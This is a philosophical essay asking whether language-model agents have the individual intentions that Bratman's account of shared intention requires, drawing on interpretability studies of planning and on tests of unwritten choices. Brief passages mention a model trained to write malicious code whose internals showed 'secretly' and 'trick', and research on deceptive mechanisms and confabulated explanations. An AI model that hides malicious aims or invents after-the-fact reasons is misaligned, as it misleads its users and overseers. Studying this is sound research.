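# Do Language-Model Agents Have the Intentions That Shared Intention Requires?

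## Shared intention, individual intention and language-model agents

Shared intention is the state of two or more agents who intend to do something together. Philosophers use the idea to explain the difference between acting with other people and merely acting alongside them. In an example from John Searle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells, people scattered around a park each run to a shelter in the middle when it begins to rain. In a second case, the same people make the same movements as members of a dance troupe performing in the park. Someone watching might see no difference, but only the dancers are doing something together. On most accounts, the two cases differ because of the dancers' intentions.

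Philosophers disagree about what a shared intention consists of. The leading view, which Michael Bratman of Stanford University has developed since the early 1990s, is reductive: it explains shared intention wholly by the attitudes of the individuals and the relations among those attitudes. (Searle holds instead that each participant has a special, irreducible kind of intention, and Margaret Gilbert appeals to joint commitment.)

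A language-model agent is a language model together with a program that runs it in a loop, feeding it text, carrying out the actions it requests and returning the results. Developers now put several of these agents on one job, and people readily say the agents are working together or intend to finish the job by Friday. Bratman's reductive account of shared intention can support these descriptions only if each agent has intentions of its own.

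### Bratman's conditions for shared intention

Bratman gave the best-known version of the account in a 1993 paper called "Shared Intention". Take two people and some activity, J, that they might do together, such as painting a house. Under the conditions, which *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, from the course Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, reproduces, the two share an intention to J if:

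1. Each of them intends that the two of them J.
2. Each intends that they J in line with, and because of, both of those intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

A subplan is a plan for carrying out part of a larger one, and subplans mesh when it is possible to carry all of them out. If one person plans to paint the whole house green and the other plans to paint it all purple, their subplans don't mesh. Shared intention requires each person to intend that the subplans mesh, and so to be ready to adjust when they clash, rather than the subplans meshing only by luck. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

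The clause requiring the agents to act because of both intentions, with subplans that fit together, excludes some odd cases. Ludwig's *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* describes two mafiosi from rival families, each under orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each intends that the two of them go to New York, and each knows the other's plan. But each plans to get there with the other in the trunk of his car, and they plainly don't share an intention to make the trip.

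Bratman argues that when the conditions hold, the pair's attitudes do for the pair what an intention does for one person. They coordinate the two people's actions and planning, and give them a framework for bargaining. For example, people who share an intention to cook dinner can argue about the menu on the assumption that they will cook together.

Bratman's book *Shared Agency* (2014) kept this core and added conditions. The participants now also intend that each respond to the other's plans and actions as the work goes on, and the requirement of mesh follows from that. Each person's intention persists only while the other's does. Each believes that the intentions depend on each other in this way, and that the joint activity will happen if the intentions last. By 1997, Bratman had also stopped presenting the conditions as necessary. They are sufficient, so people who meet them share an intention,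 but there may be other ways to share one.

Every clause here depends on individual intentions. The first condition attributes an intention to each person, and the second attributes a further intention about that first pair. The subplans are subplans of those intentions, and the common knowledge is knowledge that they exist. The later additions concern whether the intentions persist and how people respond to one another in carrying them out. Ludwig argues that the added beliefs, the interdependence and the common knowledge may all be unnecessary, because people in a desperate situation can act together with little confidence in success or in each other's persistence. Without those conditions, the account would consist almost entirely of individual intentions.

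If two language-model agents have no intentions, they do not meet the conditions in Bratman's account, the most fully developed account of shared intention. They might still share an intention, because his conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and some other accounts of shared agency require less.

Pursuing a goal is not enough for Bratman's account of shared intention, which requires planning agents. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) remarks that not all goal-directed agents are planning agents. A language-model agent that keeps working until the tests pass is goal-directed in some sense, but it is unclear whether it also has the state that planning involves.

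### What an individual intention does

*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) had already given an account of individual intention. On this planning theory, intentions are elements of partial plans and are defined by their role in later thought and action. The central case is the future-directed intention, which is being settled now on doing something later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes the book's definition of intentions as "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes" that people tend to keep without reconsidering and use in reasoning about means. A pro-attitude is any attitude in favor of doing something, so desires are pro-attitudes too.

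In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) gives two reasons why people need such states instead of always waiting to decide at the time. Deliberation takes time and effort, and people may have little of either when they need to act. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities, which is hard if nothing is settled until the last minute.

The paper uses an ordinary trip to show how intentions guide planning. A traveler who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening stops asking whether to fly on Sunday and plans the rest of the weekend around the flight. The intention also raises the question of how to get to the airport. The traveler can leave that open for a while, because plans are normally partial, but has to answer it in time. The requirement to settle on the steps needed for an intended end is called means-end coherence.

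Existing intentions also rule out some options, a role Bratman calls a filter of admissibility. An afternoon limousine would get the traveler to the airport, but the traveler has already planned to see an old friend that afternoon, so the limousine is excluded before any weighing of pros and cons. The traveler then compares the remaining options, a cab and a bus, for speed, convenience and cost. In another role, conduct control, an intention settles what the agent does when the time comes. If the traveler decides to take a cab at 6 p.m., then on seeing that it is 6 p.m., the traveler will normally at least try to take one.

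None of this would work if the traveler kept reopening the decision, so intentions also need stability, a resistance to being reopened without good reason. In another of Bratman's cases, someone has chosen the theater over a piano concert and arrives to find that the tickets cost more than expected, though still an affordable amount. The higher price gives some reason to reconsider, but reconsidering takes time, and other plans may already depend on the decision. It can therefore be reasonable to go in, even if a fresh comparison would have favored the concert. If the person had instead come to believe that getting in was impossible, they would have had to reconsider, since nobody can rationally intend what they believe they cannot do.

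Cases like this can help show whether an unfamiliar kind of agent has intentions. An agent with intentions will sometimes go to the play even when it would now judge the concert better, whereas an agent that decided everything afresh at each moment would always leave for the concert.

Bratman describes intention by norms as well as by these regularities. A person who intends to fly on Sunday but never works out how to reach the airport has made a mistake, not just behaved unusually, and is open to criticism for it. Experiments can show whether an agent's behavior fits the regularities, but philosophers dispute whether that would be enough for the agent to intend anything.

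### Desires, predictions and other people's goals

A desire can move a person to act without being an intention. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that a person can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even knowing that there is no time for both. It would be irrational to intend both with that knowledge. Intentions can also settle a choice between two equally attractive plans, which desires cannot do. People pick one plan and then arrange other things around it, although they never wanted it more than the other.

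A prediction can be hard to tell from an expression of intention because the words can be exactly the same. "I am going to fail this exam" is usually a prediction, but a student who planned to fail as a protest could use it to express an intention. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* uses this example to show that grammar, in the narrow sense, cannot mark the difference. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) refuses to base an account on our intuitive sense of the difference, however clear it may seem. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, one of her tests is whether the question "Why?" applies to what the speaker has said about the future. The question asks for the speaker's reasons for acting rather than evidence that the thing will happen.

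Anscombe also asks where the mistake lies when words and events don't match. If a shopper comes home without the milk on their list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if a neighbor had guessed that the shopper would buy milk, the mistake is in the guess.

A person can also intend to do something without believing they will do it, or believe they will do it without intending to. Someone who intends to mail the bills on the way to work, but knows they are forgetful, may not believe they will do it. And a person can fully expect to trip over a step without intending to.

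A goal that somebody else has assigned differs from both. The encyclopedia entry on shared agency gives the example of a graduate student doing rocket research that the US government funds to win the space race. The student works on exactly what the government wants but may not care about the space race at all. Someone can know a goal, take money to serve it and even advance it without intending to achieve it.

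In a note to the 1984 paper, Bratman separates two meanings of the word "plan". A plan can be an abstract structure, something like a recipe for what to do in which circumstances, that can describe what many different people are planning. A printed itinerary is a plan in this sense, and it exists whether or not anyone intends to make the trip. A plan can also be the state of having a plan, which is a state of someone's mind, and this is how Bratman uses the word.

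### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program then samples a token, meaning that it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while the model is in use. The text changes with each new token, and so do the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it processes the text.

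The rest of the agent is a harness, the program around the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in detail. Each request from a user sets off a loop:

1. The harness assembles a transcript, the text that the model is given at each call. It contains general instructions, a description of the tools the model may use, some facts about the computer it is working on, and the user's request.
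2. The model produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as running a command or opening a file.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the call and its result to the end of the transcript, and sends the whole transcript back to the model.
4. The loop stops when the model produces a message to the user with no further tool call.

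A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex keeps its calls to the model stateless, so each one contains everything the model needs and the server does not have to store the previous one. Codex can also work with any model that has a compatible interface, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), and Bolin mentions that switching models mid-conversation is one of the things that slow the loop down.

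If a model reaches some internal state on reading the tenth message, that state is still available at the two-hundredth call, provided the transcript up to that point is still there. The old transcript is an exact prefix of the new one, and in models of this kind the activations for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. So the same model goes through the same internal states for the old part, apart from small numerical differences. Usually the server stores the earlier work and reuses it instead of recomputing it (prompt caching). The agent therefore does not start from nothing at every call, and the separation between calls does not by itself show that it cannot be settled on anything.

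Sometimes the model no longer has the earlier text. A model can handle only so many tokens at once, so when a transcript gets too long, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter list of items. The list includes an encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding" of what came before. Experiments are needed to find out how much of an earlier decision survives compaction.

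People need something to carry their intentions across time as well. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) notes that an intention formed now persists, shapes what the person thinks and does in the meantime, and leads to an updated intention when the time comes. It does not, he writes, simply "reach its ghostly hand over time" and produce a later action. A person's intentions persist through memory, while a language-model agent's persist mostly through the transcript, along with any files the harness keeps.

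### Where an intention might be

Activations are one of three things in a language-model agent that could function as an intention. They are the most direct causes of what the model writes next, and some might represent a later step before any text mentions it. But reading them requires special tools, and they depend on text that compaction may remove.

Plan text is any plan in words that the agent can read, such as a note in a scratchpad, a task list or a planning file. Codex, for example, has a tool called update_plan that the model uses to write or revise its task plan. Because the harness adds tool calls to the transcript, the model can read the plan the next time it is called. Plan text is easy to inspect and can last a long time, especially in a file. But it is also easy for someone else to change, and the model may not act on it.

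The goals in the agent's prompt come from the user or the developer and tend to be the most stable of the three, partly by design. Messages in a Codex transcript have roles that mark how much weight the model should give them, from system (the most) through developer and user to assistant (the least). The model's own earlier messages have the assistant role, so an agent built this way is supposed to let the user's instructions override what it had said it would do.

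These candidates may work only in combination. A line in a task list has no effect until the model processes it, and it then affects what the model does through activations. A forgetful person's diary works similarly, and most people would say that the person, not the diary, intends to keep the appointment.

### Two agents and a database

Suppose a user asks two coding agents, A and B, to move a shop's order service to a new database without interruption. A copies the data, and B changes the code that reads it. A's task list contains the line "switch reads over after B's tests pass". Switching reads over means pointing the live service at the new database. If A does this too early, customers will get errors or find their orders missing.

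If the line expresses an intention, that intention should guide what A does and how it plans. A should switch the reads when it learns that the tests have passed, and not before. It should keep to its decision when a minor detail changes, but reconsider if it learns that the new database has lost data. It should also decide on the steps the switch needs, such as checking that every order has been copied, and rule out options that would make the switch impossible, such as deleting the new copy to free up disk space.

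The line could also be merely a forecast of what A will do. Models learn from huge amounts of text, including many records of database moves, and such a record would probably contain a line like this at this point. The forecast may even be reliable, so watching A switch the reads at the right moment would not show which reading is right.

An intervention test gives stronger evidence. It changes the candidate state and checks whether later behavior changes in line with the new content. For example, someone could edit the line to "switch reads over after the nightly backup" and see whether A waits for the backup. If A does, the line affects A's behavior and doesn't only predict it.

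But this is not conclusive, because language models tend to continue a text in a way that fits what is already there, so a written forecast can make itself true. A similar problem arises for David Velleman's proposal that intentions are expectations that fulfill themselves because people want to do what they expect to do. Bratman objected that this motive would push people just as hard to trip over a step that they expect to trip over. We can check for the problem in A by adding a line to its transcript such as "A will probably forget to compare the order counts". If A then forgets, it is conforming to whatever its transcript contains, and its compliance with the line about B's tests is much weaker evidence of intention.

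On Bratman's account, A and B share an intention to move the service only if each also intends that the two of them move it, by way of plans that fit together. Suppose that B's list reads "run the tests once reads are on the new database". Then each agent is waiting for the other. Agents with the intentions Bratman describes would be under pressure to notice the deadlock and change one of the plans, because each would intend that the plans fit together. Two agents that were only working through their lists might wait until the user stepped in.

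Whether A and B could be agents of the kind Bratman describes depends on what A's line is. The line might be A's intention, a prediction of what A will do, or a step in a plan that only the user has, as a builder's checklist can be part of an architect's plan.

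## Plans held in a model's internal activity

The line in A's task list may only record a decision that A's network had already reached. If so, A's activations should include a state about a step that A has not yet taken or written about, and that state should help cause the step. Researchers have mostly looked for such states in small writing tasks, where they know in advance what a model would be planning for.

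One method is probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to predict some fact from a model's activations. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, probed a model's activations as it read a prompt. The probes could predict features of the whole answer to come, such as its length, the characters in a story and the option the model would choose on a multiple-choice question. The researchers call this planning.

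Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, think that predicting a model's later output with a probe isn't enough to show planning. A probe could easily predict the later numbers of a model that can only print 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but that model isn't planning. Probes can also detect information that a model carries but never uses. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to run an intervention test inside the network, changing the activations and checking whether the output changes to match.

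### The rhyming couplet

The best-known test of this kind is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have picked the ending first and written toward it.

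Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and people can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They then traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". An important group was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later made the model more likely to write that word.

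The substitute copies the real network imperfectly, so Lindsey and colleagues treat a trace like this as a hypothesis. They tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. The earlier words in the line changed too. The trace suggested that "rabbit" had activated features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison.

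The team also suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at each position in turn. This had an effect only at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

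Nobody edited the text here, which avoids a problem with A's task list, where editing a line could change what A does even if the line was only a forecast. I put more weight on the suppression than on the injection, because suppression removes something the model produced on its own, while an injected feature might change the model's behavior without resembling anything the model does by itself.

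There is less evidence on how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some planned words, or the model may not always plan. Their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

### Does every model do this?

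Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It produced a good rhyme, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," but it had not planned the ending by their criteria. They count a word as planned only if a feature pushes toward it before it appears, and if suppressing that feature early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and makes the later word disappear. Gemma did not meet these criteria because its features for "habit" affected the output only at the last moment.

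The same model did plan some of its code. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which in Python means writing a "1" near the end of the line. A feature for that "1" was active eleven tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test. Of the 60 programming tasks that the model solved, the researchers' method classed 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. The results for the other 36 were unclear.

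Hanna and Ameisen studied five sizes of Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They define latent planning as having an internal representation that causes the model both to produce a specific word or concept more than one token later (forward planning) and to write a lead-in that suits that word (backward planning).

Their simplest test uses English grammar. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before "accountant", so its choice of article must depend on a noun it hasn't written yet. The largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In models that succeeded, switching off the features for the planned noun hurt performance on the "an" cases. In models that failed, boosting those features to five times their normal strength greatly improved it. Neither change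 had much effect on the "a" cases, where a model can succeed by writing the more common word.

Couplets gave a weaker result. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. It wrote most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end, features that signal a line is about to end led it to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line for those of another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward.

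Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3, and call this kind of planning universal. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations at the end of 85 first lines with the new rhyme, subtracted the average for 85 lines with the original, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single token. The models then used the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed at all. Steering could also change the middle of the line. Gemma-2-9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and after being steered toward words like "light" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

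Maar and colleagues tested separately for backward planning. They took the second lines of couplets that models had written, removed the last word, and asked the model to finish the line without showing it the first line, which had set the rhyme. In every model, the new last word had the original rhyme more often than chance would predict.

The two papers reach different conclusions about whether Qwen-3 writes lines that lead up to their rhymes, probably in part because they use different standards. Maar and colleagues test whether a line favors its rhyme at all. Hanna and Ameisen push a model toward a rhyme and test whether the line it then writes favors that rhyme more than the original line does. They keep pushing during the test, and a strong push could hide a small difference between the lines.

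The papers also differ on where the plan is. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from three families with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could often read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and more easily in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt whose first line had a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B responded clearly, producing the other rhyme 63% of the time when the swap was made at the best layer. They traced most of this effect to five attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same swap did almost nothing, even though the probes worked. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line did switch the rhyme in these two models.

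This matters because the last word sets the rhyme, so changing a model's activations there is a lot like changing the prompt so that the first line ends differently. Someone who forgot about the rhyme until the end of the second line and then looked back would also write a different ending if the first line had changed. A different ending is therefore weak evidence of a plan unless the words before it also change in a way that helps set up the new ending. Maar and colleagues disagree with Hanna and Ameisen on this point.

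The strict form of latent planning seems to be real but inconsistent across models and tasks. The evidence is good for Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes, some of Gemma-2-2B's code and simple grammar in Qwen-3, but disputed for couplets in most open models. All of these models are far weaker than the ones that run agents today, in which planning may be more common. Planning increases with size in Qwen-3, but size can't be the only factor, since Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the line break to plan and the smaller Gemma-3-27B does.

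Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training also affects how much a model plans. In basic training, a model sees the correct next word whatever it predicted, so it loses little by failing to prepare. A model that learns from its own outputs, through reinforcement learning, has to continue from a badly chosen "a" and might learn to plan more.

### Williams's five properties

A representation of "rabbit" that shapes a line of verse does something like what an intention does. How much like it? Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, takes up that question in a paper called "Intention-like representations in language models?". According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, he picks out five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions and checks two kinds of internal representation against them. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language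 Models Have Intentions?*, he names the five:

1. **Directive function.** An intention serves to change the world to match its content, whereas a belief serves to match the world.
2. **Distality.** People can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
3. **Abstraction.** An intention can be as exact as a dance step or as loose as getting a well-paid job.
4. **Commitment.** An intention settles what the agent will do and resists being reopened. (This covers both conduct control and stability.)
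5. **Planning.** An intention leads to further intentions about means and rules out conflicting ones.

One of his candidates is the output feature, which pushes a model toward a particular output, such as "rabbit" in the couplet. The other is the function vector, a pattern of activations that stands for a task. A model given the pairs rich–poor, old–young and big–small, then the word "up", will usually answer "down". Eric Todd and colleagues found a vector inside the model that helps produce this behavior. When they inserted the vector while a model was processing the word "common", with no examples, the model answered "rare". Other vectors did the same for tasks such as translating a word into Spanish or naming a country's capital.

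Both candidates have a directive function in the sense that they cause the behavior they represent. Williams raises two complications. The first is that some philosophers think a thing's function depends on its history. For example, a heart is for pumping blood because pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. In basic training, a language model predicts text that people wrote and produces none of its own, so its features may not have developed to direct anything. The second is that a feature might have only a descriptive role while the model is still reading a prompt. This seems less serious for the "rabbit" feature, which is active on the last token of the prompt, just as the model starts writing.

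Function vectors and rhyme plans are both fairly abstract. A function vector for opposites applies to any word that has an opposite. A model planning an "-ight" rhyme still has to choose between "light" and "night", much as a traveler with a flight booked still has to choose between a cab and a bus. But Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept point in nearly unrelated directions when researchers extract them from open-ended questions rather than multiple-choice ones. A person who intends to name the opposite of a word has the same intention in both formats. The paper also reports another set of vectors that varies less with format.

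Anthropic researchers have since found more abstract content with a newer tool, which lists the words that a model is poised to say now or later. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, and the tool showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, the tool showed "secretly" and "trick". These words describe how a task is going or what it is for, which is closer to the content of a person's intention than a rhyme is.

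Williams thinks the evidence for planning is strongest for output features. The need for a rhyme activates "rabbit" and "habit", which are means of meeting it, and "rabbit" then influences the words leading up to it. Bratman's means-end coherence requires more than this, though. A traveler who has a flight on Sunday and no way to reach the airport is under pressure to find one. The couplet studies don't show what happens when a model has a planned ending and no good way to reach it.

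Williams concludes that language models have states that resemble intentions in many respects and differ from them in important ones, and he doubts that the question has a clear yes-or-no answer. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out a stricter method, which would count an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention if it meets the functional profile of exactly one of them. Williams leaves room for states that meet part of a profile. He takes a more confident position in a co-written paper on AI and art, whose abstract argues that three kinds of intention proposed as necessary for authorship may all arise in at least some generative models.

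### Are the models committed or only biased?

Williams thinks the candidate intentions do worst on commitment. At the line break, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" are both active in Claude, and both influence what follows. Williams suggests that because the program samples each token at random, the model might write "rabbit" in seven runs out of ten and something else in the others. An intention, unlike a desire, is supposed to settle what the agent will do. On this view, the features bias the model toward an ending without committing it to one.

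The problem comes more from rival endings staying active than from the random picking of tokens. A program can always take the most likely token instead, which is how Lindsey and colleagues produced the original couplet. The same prompt then gives the same ending every time, but "habit" is still active beside "rabbit". A fixed outcome also doesn't show that the agent had settled on it, since a person's strongest desire could win every time without any decision.

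Williams suspects that this is fundamental to these networks, because they always have many features active at once. But the number of rival plans can vary. Nainani and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma-2-2B, one with only basic training and one that Google had also trained to follow instructions. On a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the basic version had one plan active for the right formula and another for a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the wrong plan, it wrote the right formula. The instruction-trained version had only the right plan. This is one example, but it suggests that training can remove a rival plan before the model writes anything.

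A different argument starts from how companies train chatbots. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) points out that philosophers often distinguish intentions from mere objectives because an intention involves a commitment that narrows what the agent considers. Chatbots learn to choose outputs that score well, and the paper expresses doubt that this involves commitment to any particular outcome. I don't find this decisive, because we can't infer much from that training about what a network does internally to get a high score. A network that can do only so much computing per token might score better by settling some things early. Experiments like the ones on rhyme could test whether it does.

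One reply to Williams is that the written token may itself settle how the model will continue. Once the model has written "like a starving", the line can hardly end in "habit", because each token joins the transcript and constrains every token after it. *Intention Collapse* (2026) describes generation in roughly this way, as an irreversible collapse of a rich internal state into one sequence of words. It doesn't matter much if the token was chosen by chance, since Bratman's planner can pick arbitrarily between two equally attractive plans and be fully committed afterward.

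I think the reply is half right. The agent is more than its network, and choosing a token does close off options. But a token mostly settles only itself. Writing "like" makes "rabbit" more likely, but the model could still end with some other animal, and once it has written "rabbit" it has already acted. A future-directed intention has to settle the ending before the model writes it. A token could do that if it were part of a plan, such as a note that the poem will end with "rabbit". But then the plan text would be settling the ending, and we would again have to ask whether the agent is settled on the plan or is only continuing a document that contains one.

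A better experiment would test the plan's stability directly. The couplet experiments change the plan and observe how the line changes. An experimenter could instead leave the plan alone and, in the middle of the line, force in an awkward word that suits "habit" better than "rabbit". A model that was only biased toward "rabbit" would tend to switch to "habit", whereas one with something like a commitment would more often still find a way to end on "rabbit", and would give it up when no sensible line could end that way.

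### How far ahead the plans reach

The remaining question is distality, or how far ahead the plans reach. Williams finds that they have some range but asks how much, and in these experiments it is about a line. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. When they ran similar probes on ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from how common each word is. Dong and colleagues' probes reached further, to the length of a whole answer, but they show only that the information is present in the model's internal activity.

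In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study an agent that has to find its way across a grid, combining tests of its behavior with analysis of its internal representations. They note that there is not yet an established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

A's plan to switch to the new database spans a much longer period than a plan for a rhyme. A state in A's activations that functioned as an intention would have to form when A decides on the switch, have little visible effect through perhaps hundreds of tool calls, and then lead A to make the switch when B reports that its tests have passed.

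## Decisions that are never written down

Suppose agent A can switch the order service to the new database at 2 a.m. or at 3 a.m., and neither time is better. A tells the user "I have decided when to do the switch" and goes back to copying data. It doesn't name a time, and no file or task list contains one. A person who said this would remember the time, but A probably hasn't decided anything.

The transcript fixes the model's activations at each call. Prompt caching doesn't change this, because it only avoids processing old text again, as *Think or Remember* (2026) describes. The only random step is when the program picks a token. If A writes the same words in a run where it supposedly chose 2 a.m. and in one where it supposedly chose 3 a.m., the activations are also the same, so nothing distinguishes the two supposed choices.

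A model can still have an unwritten plan if the text determines that plan. In the couplet experiment, Claude's features for "rabbit" were active before the word appeared, but the first line of the poem was enough to produce them, so they would appear again in any run with the same text. A model can't have an unwritten choice that might have gone either way, which is the kind Bratman's planner makes when picking one of two equally attractive plans.

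*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tests this directly with a game in which a model is supposed to have secretly picked one of ten options. When no option appeared in the transcript, the model's later answers were spread across all ten. When the transcript contained the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the model gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability. Once the model had openly made a choice, its later preference and explanations matched that choice in about 99% of continuations. An agent's fluent account of why it decided something is therefore poor evidence that it had decided before anyone asked.

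### Thinking of a number

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 17 models. Latent state persistence is their term for a model's ability to retain information over several steps without writing it down. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to n and not to say it. They then inserted a scripted reply in which the model appeared to confirm that it had thought of one. Finally, they asked whether the number was i, requiring a "Yes" or "No" answer. They asked each question in a separate run, with 200 runs for every value of i.

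The researchers took the probability of "Yes" for each i and added these probabilities up:

P(Yes to 1) + P(Yes to 2) + … + P(Yes to n)

If a model picks one number before it is asked whether its number is i, and answers honestly, it says "Yes" exactly when i is the number it picked. The probability of "Yes" to i is then the probability that the model picked i. Because the model picks exactly one number, these probabilities add up to 1 across all the numbers. The numbers don't have to be equally likely. For example, a model that always picks 7 has a probability of 1 for 7 and 0 for the rest.

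With n = 10, a model that answers "Yes" 30% of the time to every question has a total of 3, as if it had three numbers in mind. A model that always answers "No" has a total of 0. The real totals for n = 10 were mostly close to 0:

| Model | Total |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May and November 2024), GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |
| o1-mini, QwQ-32B | about 0.005 |
| o4-mini | 0.03 |
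| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.045 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.195 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were judging how likely each guess was to be right. With ten options, any single guess is probably wrong, so "No" is the more likely reply every time.

Three models came close to 1, but a total of 1 doesn't prove that a model held a number. A model that says "Yes" at random one time in ten also has a total of 1. Huang and colleagues' further tests of the August GPT-4o suggest that its score was such a coincidence. With n = 3, its total was 2.18, so it said "Yes" to about 73% of the questions. The total was about 2 with n = 9 and 0.08 with n = 20.

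The model's answers for n = 10 also count against its having held a number. It said "Yes" to 7 in 60.5% of runs, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. Since the text before the question was identical in every run, any number the model held would have been the same each time, and an honest model would have said "Yes" only to that number, in every run. With much less random sampling, "Yes" to 7 rose to 89.5%. This is the closest the study comes to finding a held number, but a habit of agreeing to 7, which is also people's favorite answer to this sort of question, would look the same.

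In a second game, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, and GPT-4o got through without a contradiction in 13.5% of them. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings of weight, length and so on, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of trials. The game therefore seems mostly to measure how well a model handles a long series of comparisons, though Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions mainly to the model not having an object in mind.

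A third test imitated a magic trick. The model had to think of four numbers and follow instructions for shuffling and discarding them, after which the last number left should match one it had set aside earlier. Models that answered without reasoning mostly failed, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, succeeded in all 150 trials. That doesn't show that R1 held the four numbers from the start, because the earlier replies were scripted and R1 could make up any four numbers at the final question and work through the whole trick then.

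All of these models are much less capable than current ones. A stronger model could tell a more consistent story, but two runs with the same transcript would still not differ.

### Playing Hangman

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turn the argument about transcripts into a proof. Suppose the letters so far fit both "puzzle" and "muzzle", and the player now guesses "p". The host must say yes if the word is "puzzle" and no if it is "muzzle". A model that has only the public conversation to go on is equally likely to say yes in both cases, so it can't be guaranteed to answer correctly in both.

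The proof rules out only a secret word that could have been a different one. A model that played "puzzle" in every game would never contradict itself, because its weights would fix the word.

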